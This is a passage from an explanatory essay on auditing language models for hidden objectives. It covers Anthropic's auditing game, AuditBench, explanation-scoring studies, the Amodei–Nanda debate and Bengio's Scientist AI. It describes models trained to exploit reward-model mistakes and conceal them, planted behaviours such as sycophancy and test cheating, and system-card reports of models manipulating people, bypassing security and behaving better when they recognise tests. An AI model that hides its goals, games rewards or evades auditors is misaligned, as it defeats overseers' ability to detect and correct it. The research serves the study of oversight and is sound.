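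People who worry about inner optimisers would expect some sufficiently capable models to show a consistent preference, perhaps only when the stakes are high or the model has good evidence that people will act on its answer. A few hundred queries could miss a preference that appears so rarely, so a clean result wouldn't reassure them. People who worry about imitation would expect the forecasts to change with the apparent author, so they would vary the prompt while keeping the details about the bank the same.

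The most informative test would be of a very capable model whose complete training record contains no reward for consequences. If it still favoured predictable outcomes across many banks, sceptics would have to explain where the preference came from. Some other results would not settle the dispute. Sceptics already accept that a model selected on live accuracy may steer, so finding one would not change their view. The other side would not be surprised by a weak model that doesn't steer, because the effect on the simulated news site appeared only above 60% accuracy.

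## A language model trained to hide its objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of whether audits can uncover a model's hidden goal. The test required a model known to have one, so researchers gave a language model a strange goal and trained it not to admit to it. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. Because the researchers planted the goal, the exercise can show how well people look for hidden goals but not how often such goals arise.

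### A goal built from 52 mistakes

Companies train assistants such as Anthropic's Claude partly with a *reward model*, a second AI trained to imitate people's judgements of answers. Training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so if the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the assistant may learn to exploit them.

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly gave high scores to any recipe that contained chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up blog posts and academic papers that described all 52 as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and kept the other five for a test.

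The model also exploited mistakes that this second round of training had left out. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, because the 52 have nothing in common except that the documents described reward models as favoring them. The researchers concluded that the model's goal was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The two-bank test for forecasters relies on the same reasoning.

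### What the four teams found

Three teams received the model and a representative sample of its training data, and the fourth had no training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and which other bad behaviours had the same cause. To win, a team had to say that the model was exploiting reward models' mistakes and list all 52 behaviours.

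Auditors found many oddities by talking to the model. Its sushi recipe included chocolate, with the vague explanation that chocolate added depth of flavour. When they asked it to rate its own sycophancy, its answer was 8.5 out of 10. They also wrote the first few words of its answer themselves, so that the answer looked like private notes. The rest of the answer sometimes showed that the model was deliberately avoiding any mention of reward models.

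The team without the training data failed, while all three winning teams got the full answer by finding the small part of that data that described the mistakes. They could then read the list or ask the model for all its information on the subject.

There were only four teams, and they differed in their access to the model as well as to its training data, so their results don't establish that auditors need training data. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* also doubted that the losing team was as skilled as people who trick models professionally.

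The made-up documents are a bigger problem. In the same discussion, one of the researchers wrote that these documents plausibly made all the auditing techniques work better. When the model generated text from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the results revealed information about the mistakes, which the researcher called an artefact of the training. At that rate, an auditor who generated 125 texts would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such text. A model that developed a goal through rewards alone might have no documents about that goal in its training data to leak.

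### Splitting a network's activity into features

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool meant to split a network's internal activity into parts that people can name.

People can rarely match a single unit in a language model to a single concept. The model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate them. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one word. The autoencoder approximates it as

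$$\hat x = b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is a pattern called a feature, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and $b$ is a fixed starting point. The list of features is very long, but only a few should be active at once. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1+f_2+f_3+\dots).$$

The first part is the error of the approximation. The second is a penalty for activity, and the number $\lambda$ sets its size.

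Suppose a network has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activity at some word is (0.71, 0.71). The first two features can reproduce it with a strength of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.42. The third can reproduce it alone with a strength of 1, so the autoencoder uses the third. That is correct if the network was representing the third concept, but wrong if it was representing the first two together. The approximation is perfect in both cases, so its accuracy is no evidence of which concepts the network was representing.

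Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, or by having a language model look at them. In the auditing game, the winning researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that became active. One of them was most active on the documents about reward models' mistakes.

Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first, because the tool seemed to have extracted something the model was hiding. But then an ordinary search of the training data for texts close in meaning to the same sentence found the documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving, so finding the documents didn't require looking inside the model.

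Searching the training data fails when the auditor has fewer clues. If she notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches for similar texts, she finds more recipes. But while the model writes that recipe, some features for reward models' mistakes are active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is the same kind of evidence as the ablations in the addition network, and it is much better than a suggestive label. However, the researchers already knew the cause in this case. They concluded that their work did not yet establish whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

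### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat the test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had it audit 56 models instead of one. The models are all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter their users, others invent citations about AI safety, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

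The researchers implanted each behaviour in four models. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, and two from 40,000 documents that described it. In each pair, one model resisted confessing and the other resisted more strongly.

The auditor could chat with its target in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

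The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. One had the model continue text with no chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the opening words of its answer. Each worked well only when another language model wrote many varied prompts for it and returned all the results.

| Auditor's extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
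|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the auditor often did not use its tools. It used no raw text in two thirds of the audits where it could have.

Honesty steering is a white-box tool that adds a pattern to the target's internal activity to make it more honest. It hindered the audit because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false reports. The other white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. How useful these other tools were depended heavily on how the target had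 learned its behaviour.

| Target learned from | Resistance to confessing | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Raw text with helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better | Found 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | Found 82.6% |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | Little or no gain |

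The last row is the most worrying because the auditor found only 22.2% of the behaviours in those models, averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If researchers had tested only the models in the first row, they would have thought white-box tools were a clear improvement.

Results varied just as much between individual behaviours. One behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Using chat alone, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 audits of the easier document-trained version. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw features related to AI regulation, asked about it and succeeded in 8 of 16 audits. With activation oracles and two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool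 helped the auditor find this, but having the target write the user's messages did, because the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

Useful evidence did not always lead the auditor to the right answer. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

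Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely, because narrow training changes only a small and readable part of the network. Every one of the 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor always had to make ten guesses, so the results don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. Such false alarms were the main weakness of the query audits of clinical models.

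### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

When a model misbehaves in ordinary use, nobody has a list of planted causes to check an explanation against. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores explanations of a model's answer by whether they help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes.

In one example, a user asks Google's model Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gives the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The error came from the names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma got the range wrong in 1 of 30 attempts.

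The researchers automated this kind of investigation. A language model read Gemma's answers to thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and picked out surprising behaviour. It then edited the prompts and ran them again to see which edits changed the behaviour. Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15.

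Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 1,294 of these claims about Gemma. Claude always had the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use a tool that read Gemma's internal activity.

| Evidence available to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |

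A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity at each word in ordinary sentences. None of the three tools helped. They didn't help OpenAI's GPT-5.5 either, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, its score falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools usually identified the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it led to, but almost never the connection between them. In a check of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the connection for three. The descriptions mostly made Claude more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

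Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason such tools had done better in auditing games. An implanted behaviour shows up as something out of place, such as reward models in an omelette recipe, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt and doesn't look suspicious there.

By this measure, explaining a model means predicting the result of an intervention, which Pearl would write as p(answer | do(edit)). For pneumonia patients, learning that result required an experiment nobody could ethically run, but anyone who can prompt a language model can change one word and try again. Predicting and explaining are therefore much less different when the question is how a model's output depends on its input, though this doesn't explain how the model computes that output.

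The result has limited meaning because nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit they could simply make. The tools would be most valuable where no edit can answer the question, such as when a model behaves well and auditors want to know whether it had recognised a test without saying so. The researchers regard failure on the easier questions about edits as a bad sign for these harder ones.

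That is a reasonable inference, but it applies only to tools that read a model's features without changing them. The researchers did not let the predictor switch features on and off, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Switching features had identified the cause of the chocolate omelette.

They also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to judge such claims about their own behaviour, and trained each on the same claims about the other. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Other researchers have found such an advantage in a narrower task, so the question is still open, but a model's account of why it did something does not deserve extra trust just because it is describing itself.

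### Amodei and Nanda on finding deception

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers must learn to interpret models before the models become much more powerful. He thinks behaviour is unreliable evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would behave well when it suited its purposes. He writes that relying on behaviour is a bit like trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

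He wants a check-up for AI, something like an MRI scan, that would very likely reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly that researchers will have one within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He worries that very powerful AI could arrive first.

Several teams in the auditing game found the flaw, and some made good use of interpretability tools, so Amodei cites the game as progress. But a text search worked as well as the tool that led to the quickest success. The game is weak evidence that auditors need to see inside a model, and somewhat better evidence that they need its training data.

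In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda disagrees about how reliable such tools can become. Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was the first author of the study of the addition network, and once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He agrees with Amodei that a clever model could fake good behaviour, but he thinks people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers usually have no independent way to check the results.

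Researchers also have trouble proving that something is absent from a model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, researchers had identified at most about 3% of them, and a search that turned up no deceptive feature would be weak evidence that none exists.

Even with good tools, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have one, and an audit detects 58% of these, as the best tool in AuditBench did, with no false positives. Then 942 models pass, and 42 of them (4.5%) have a hidden goal, compared with 10% before the audit. If the audit detects only 22%, as with the most resistant models, 8% of the models that pass have a hidden goal.

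Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability, without expecting near-certainty from any of them. Suppose each method detects 60% of hidden goals and their mistakes are unrelated. Two methods together would detect 84%, and it would take eight to reach 99.9%, which is roughly what Nanda means by high reliability. But if each method also wrongly flagged 10% of models without hidden goals, at least one of the eight would flag 57% of those models. Real methods would probably do worse, because they tend to miss the same difficult cases.

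The evidence since 2025 favours Nanda's view, at least for the tools that exist. Amodei's argument implies that internal evidence should be most useful when a model hides its behaviour well. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped with some of the models that hid their behaviour less well, but made the auditor do worse on those that hid it best. However, most black-box tools also failed on the hardest models, and the auditor was a fairly small language model that often misused what it had.

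The experiments did not settle whether Amodei's scan is possible. He puts much of his hope in *circuits*, groups of features whose connections show how one step in a model's computation leads to the next. Tracing circuits might supply the causal links missing from the tools' output in Karvonen's study. Amodei's deadlines also have not passed. Nanda cautions that he is forecasting future research, and that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't anticipate.

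The two also disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda thinks interpretability is still worth funding, and he corrected his post after noticing that Amodei had never explicitly called it the only reliable path. By December, he had moved his team away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods it could test on current ones, as described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he likes because they are simple and work.

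### Internal evidence in system cards

AI companies publish a *system card* with a major new model that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's cards from 2026 show internal evidence being used both to find suspicious behaviour and to check what caused it, and the experiments support both uses.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. With Claude Mythos Preview in April, it also used features to search the model's training records. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, an automated system flagged transcripts in which particular features were unusually active, and found cases where the model had manipulated people or bypassed security. In one transcript, a feature labelled as guilt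 and shame over wrongdoing became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

*Section 4a*, from the same website, reports that such signs of concealment and rule-breaking regularly accompanied the model's bad actions, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals. The feature's label shows that the feature is most active on text about guilt, not that the model felt guilty. But testers could read the flagged transcripts and judge the actions, so the tool was useful even if its labels were imprecise.

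When Anthropic suppressed the activity inside Claude Opus 4.7 that represents being in a test, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in recent earlier models. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, though the suppression may also have disturbed other things. Anthropic disclosed the finding and released the model.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic uses these tools on questions where nobody has the right answer to check against, and hedges most of the examples. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, praises how honestly the card describes its limits but argues that some of its reassuring verdicts are more confident than the methods justify.

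In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The company attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so it was responding to what its models had done rather than to anything it had seen inside them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the new rating and refers to the company's August risk report for the reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at "low".

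### What carries over to models that only predict

All the models in the auditing experiments were assistants that researchers had trained further to give them a particular aim or habit. Several of the auditors' best methods depend on this.

An auditor can't interview a model that outputs only a stroke patient's risk of death, or have it continue a text. A language model trained only to predict text can continue any text, but its output is harder to interpret. If it writes a confession by an AI with a secret goal, it may only be predicting what the author of such a document would write. The assistant in the auditing game, by contrast, revealed facts that its trainers had taught it, and those facts could be checked against its training data.

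The training data may also reveal much less. The winning teams found documents that described the reward models' mistakes. But if a bank forecaster learned to steer by training on past records, there would be no suspicious document to find, because the records for a forecaster that didn't steer would look exactly the same.

For a similar reason, features would be harder to use. A model has no good reason to represent reward models while writing an omelette recipe, so that feature looks suspicious. But an honest forecaster may need to represent how depositors will react to its forecast. Finding such a feature would not show that the model chose its forecast to produce a particular reaction. Switching the feature off might not show this either, because it could also change an honest model's published forecast. The auditor would still need to compare forecasts for banks with calm depositors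 and banks with nervous ones.

The general method applies to forecasters better than the tools do. Researchers could train some forecasters to steer, as Hudson did in toy environments, and others on past records alone, then give auditors a mixture of the two without saying which was which. The results would show how many steering forecasters the auditors caught and how many of the others they wrongly flagged. None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench is a tendency to steer forecasts, and neither AuditBench nor the original auditing game included a model with no hidden behaviour or objective.

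## Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals

Auditors of finished models miss many hidden goals, and would probably find a steering forecaster harder to catch than the assistants they have practised on. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to train a predictor without creating an incentive for it to acquire a goal. He and his colleagues proposed the design, called Scientist AI, in February 2025. Bengio then launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, and in mid-2026 his team published a formal argument for its safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

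The team blames unwanted goals on how companies train today's language models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people deceiving others and protecting themselves. Developers then reward the models for answers that evaluators like, and so for their effect on people. Earlier proposals for a safe "oracle" tried to confine a powerful system that might already have goals. Bengio's team hopes to keep goals from forming, so that people could trust the Predictor because they know how it was trained.

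### Separating facts from claims

Before training, the developers would turn every document into statements that are definitely true. They would state direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and record every other claim as something a source said, with the source and date. For example, the data could state that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor then has to infer from the rest of the data whether the claim is true.

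An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of being insolvent. A careful newspaper would report its insolvency with probability 0.60 if the bank were insolvent and 0.02 if it were not. Once the report appears, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{insolvent}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{0.05\times0.60}{0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.02}\approx0.61.$$

If the report comes instead from a gossip site that would print it with probability 0.30 if true and 0.25 if false, the probability that the bank is insolvent is about 0.06. The Predictor is supposed to learn this probability, using the source as evidence, whereas a model trained to continue text learns how likely people are to write that the bank is insolvent.

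This removes one way steering could happen. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a language model asked to continue a forecast dated 2035 might imitate an AI author with aims of its own. A user of Scientist AI would ask directly whether the bank will suffer a run, so the Predictor would have no author to imitate.

Sorting statements into facts and claims will be hard. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but not how to do it, and even their examples leave room for disagreement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an account for general readers, lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while the formal paper treats published scientific theories as claims. Entering a false statement as a fact is a worse mistake than entering a true one as a claim, because training will push the Predictor to treat the false statement as certain, whereas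 it can still come to believe a true claim.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor takes a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a starting set of beliefs called the prior. The prior covers a vast range of possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Bengio's team calls this target honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on what effects the answers might have, though an honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

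Because the target is built from causal models, users could ask about the effects of interventions, which the Pittsburgh pneumonia models could not predict. Given only the hospital records, the ideal Predictor should be very unsure what would happen to asthma patients sent home, but if it also had what doctors have written about asthma, it should predict a high risk. Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly, so the Predictor would be a neural network trained to approximate it.

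A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that would help to answer a question. If someone asks whether the bank will suffer a run, the Explainer might propose "the bank is insolvent". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.61, as above, and also estimates the chance of a run in each case, say 0.70 if the bank is insolvent and 0.10 if it is not. Its answer is then

$$0.61\times0.70+0.39\times0.10\approx0.47.$$

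The full system would average over several sets of proposed statements. Whenever the data show that someone made a claim, the Explainer must also propose that the claim is true, so that the Predictor learns to estimate the truth of things nobody has measured.

A user can read these steps and dispute one of them. But the Explainer does not make the Predictor interpretable, because 0.61, 0.70 and 0.10 all come from a neural network that nobody can read. The readable model in the FICO contest had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since one of its inputs was an unexplained prediction.

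### The guardrail

LawZero illustrates the last part of the design with an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a probability of 55%. Before releasing that number, a program called the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the user gets the answer and if the user doesn't. The designers specify in advance which harms count. Here the risk is 30% if the user gets the answer, so the Scaffold withholds it.

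The formal rule compares the two risks in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}.$$

The Scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. If the risk without the answer is 1%, $\Delta$ is about 3.7, so the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. An answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05 increases a 1% risk to only 1.05%, which would fall below most thresholds. But if the log-odds increases from 100 such answers add, the risk rises from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that a long series of acceptable answers is also acceptable as a whole. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for a question about a toxin, but a doctor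 deciding whether to send a patient home may do more harm without a prediction than with one.

The guardrail also depends on the Predictor it guards. If the Predictor understates the risks of its own answers, the Scaffold will release them. The safety argument is mainly about how likely training is to produce a Predictor that does this.

### Training that ignores consequences

A training process is *consequence-invariant* if no training signal depends on what the model's outputs cause. This applies to the measure of error, the way training adjusts the weights and the choice between saved versions. Under this condition, developers may not reward the Predictor for good outcomes or keep whichever version's forecasts came closest to later events. Selection of that kind produced manipulation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast the effects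 of its own answers, and may add later events to the data for a new training run.

When several forecasts would be self-confirming, like 0.40 and 0.95 for the calm bank, the Scaffold picks one by a written rule that outsiders can read and object to, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

The team also gives a stricter, mathematical definition. Suppose future events are relabelled so that every relabelled future is exactly as probable under the prior as the original, while the past stays the same. Training must then treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. The paper also applies this idea to a finished Predictor, using the example of a number that moves one step up or down at a time, partly in response to forecasts. If up and down are symmetric, a consequence-invariant Predictor that pulls the number towards +5 from one side must pull it equally hard towards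 −5 from the other. It therefore cannot drive the number to +5 from every starting point, but it could still drive it to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

How much this protects people depends on how many outcomes have an equally probable alternative, which the paper does not analyse. A bank run and a quiet week would rarely be equally probable, because quiet weeks have been much more common in the past.

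Selection can also happen outside the training code. If customers leave forecasters that had a bad year, they are selecting partly on consequences, however carefully each company trained its model. This pressure would be weak with only a handful of competitors, but a rule about one company's training cannot remove it.

### The safety bound

Training that never rewards steering could still accidentally produce a harmful Predictor, such as one that contains an inner optimiser or has an unlucky pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the combined probability of all such accidents. They call a Predictor dangerous, whatever the cause, if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering any question.

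They then group all possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. Some share of each group is dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such share in any group when the networks have random starting weights. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any group, at any point in training. The bound is

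$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The following table uses invented numbers and a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 100.

| Training loss | Dangerous share before training | Highest possible share after training | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 5% |
| Medium | 10 in a billion | 10 in 10 million | 25% |
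| Low | 4 in a billion | 4 in 10 million | 70% |

The largest share before training is 10 in a billion, so the bound is 100 times that, or one in a million. Weighting each group by the chance that training ends there gives about half that, so the bound is slightly pessimistic.

If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is instead a billion, the bound becomes 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With these shares, the bound is useless whenever $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 100 million or more. A value of a billion is possible. If every training run that ended in the high-loss group produced a dangerous Predictor, training would have multiplied the share of dangerous Predictors in that group by exactly a billion.

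The bound is simple arithmetic that hardly anyone would dispute, but people can dispute whether the two numbers are small. Nobody has measured either, and the paper acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice.

### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

The team's argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. In one of its examples, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to many healthy users. Suppose there are 100 users and the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each. If 1% of Predictors make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

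$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

The paper gives this number only for a sense of scale, and the bound does not assume independence. But real mistakes often share a cause. In Liu and Yang's study of simulated patients, one gap in the death records made a network underestimate the risk for older women farmers in general. If 1% of Predictors shared a fault that made them rate all flattery as harmless, and that fault were enough to pass all 10,000 replies, the dangerous share would be 1%.

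An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. A Predictor's errors on 1,000 questions, for example, can be represented as an arrow in a space with 1,000 dimensions. If ten of the questions are critical for safety and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those ten account for 1% of its squared length on average. The chance that they account for half or more is below $10^{-350}$, according to the paper's formula.

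That calculation is correct, but neural networks do not make errors in random directions. Similar questions tend to get similar errors. The paper warns that harmful errors could stop being rare if they lie along directions in which a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

### Whether training could favour them

The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence-invariance. If no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, training can concentrate on them only if danger happens to correlate with something that does affect training, such as how steeply the loss changes as the weights change.

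The addition network shows that training can find a very rare kind of network among many that fit the data equally well, even when nobody rewards what makes it rare. Nearly all the networks that fit its training pairs would have given wrong answers for most other pairs, yet weight decay led training to one that got almost all of them right. Nothing suggests that training would favour dangerous Predictors in the same way, but the example gives some reason for caution, because their rarity would not be enough to rule it out.

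The starting point matters too, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ describes networks before training. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a pre-trained language model. If it did, the starting networks would already have learned from text full of human aims, and the argument that few of them are dangerous would be much weaker. This could matter in practice, because TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, a report on LawZero's launch, mentions plans to use open-source models in training the system. The formal paper suggests fine-tuning a language model with the Predictor's training method as an experiment, to compare the method with ordinary training, but the bound would not automatically apply to the result.

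| Part of the argument | Support for it |
|---|---|
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small | Argued from the coordination that harm requires |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small | Argued from consequence-invariance |
| The Predictor gets close to the posterior | Assumed, given enough computing |
| The posterior's own answers are safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |
| The acceptable increase in risk | Chosen by the designers |

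The paper has a simpler fallback for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. If more computing brings the Predictor ever closer to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This argument uses neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$, but it doesn't show how much computing is enough. And because the posterior misses hazards that the data contain no evidence of, a Predictor that matches it perfectly will miss them too.

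### What an auditor could check

An auditor of Scientist AI could do much of her work without examining the network's internals. She could start by drawing data records at random and checking that the developers had labelled claims as claims. If she found no mistakes in 3,000 records, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 were mislabelled overall. In a billion records, that still allows nearly a million claims mislabelled as facts. Random sampling would also be a poor way to find a few planted records, and the paper's argument does not cover data chosen to cause harm.

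Next she could read the training code and look for any place where real-world outcomes affect the weights or the choice between versions. People wrote that code, so she has a far better chance of understanding it than the weights. She would also need evidence that this code had produced this Predictor, perhaps by rerunning part of the training. But reading the code can show only that it contains no explicit reward for consequences. The team describes the stricter mathematical property as "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior".

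The Explainer's traces allow a more direct test. In the bank example, the auditor could tell the Predictor that the bank is solvent and check whether its forecast of a run falls from 0.47 to about 0.10. If the forecast barely moved, the trace would not accurately explain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues likewise judged explanations by whether they predict the effect of a change.

She could also test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system many times from different starting points and searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would do little to confirm it, because even if she could recognise every dangerous Predictor and found none in 1,000 runs, the true share could easily be as high as 0.3%. That is 3,000 times the largest share given in the invented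 table for Predictors after training.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

None of these checks shows whether the Predictor's answers match what it internally represents. Suppose a bank falsifies its accounts so well that no human examiner would notice, but a network trained on payment records comes to represent that money is missing. If someone asks whether the bank is solvent, the network's answer might be based on what it represents or on what an examiner would conclude. If the examiners were right in every training case, both rules fit the training data perfectly, so nobody can tell from that data which one the network has learned. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called the task of getting answers based on what the network represents *eliciting latent knowledge*.

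Scientist AI partly addresses this problem by separating facts from claims. A user can ask for the probability that the bank is insolvent, and separately for the probability that an examiner will say so. The team expects the first question to keep its ordinary meaning because the idea of insolvency has to help explain many different records, including payments, court filings and reports in several languages. A network that gave the word a different meaning should explain those records less well. The Explainer also helps because it has to state the reasons for a prediction in words, and training penalises reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

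*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* still describes the problem as only partly solved. The network may represent things that it cannot put into words, so no trace will contain them. An inner optimiser could also produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The team proposes testing whether the Predictor's answers stay consistent when questions are paraphrased or translated, and whether they properly distinguish a fact from somebody's claim about it. Those tests would catch a confused network but might miss one that always reports what the best-informed human would believe, because its answers would also be consistent.

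The team says its bound does not need a full solution, because it counts harmful outputs regardless of what the network represents. Hidden knowledge does no harm if the Predictor's answers are safe. If the Predictor uses that knowledge to understate risks enough to make harm likely, the bound already counts it in the dangerous share. This reasoning is valid, but it means $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ have to account for every deceptive network that the traces fail to expose. Tools such as sparse autoencoders might one day give independent evidence about such networks, but the argument does not rely on these tools.

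### Objections and exclusions

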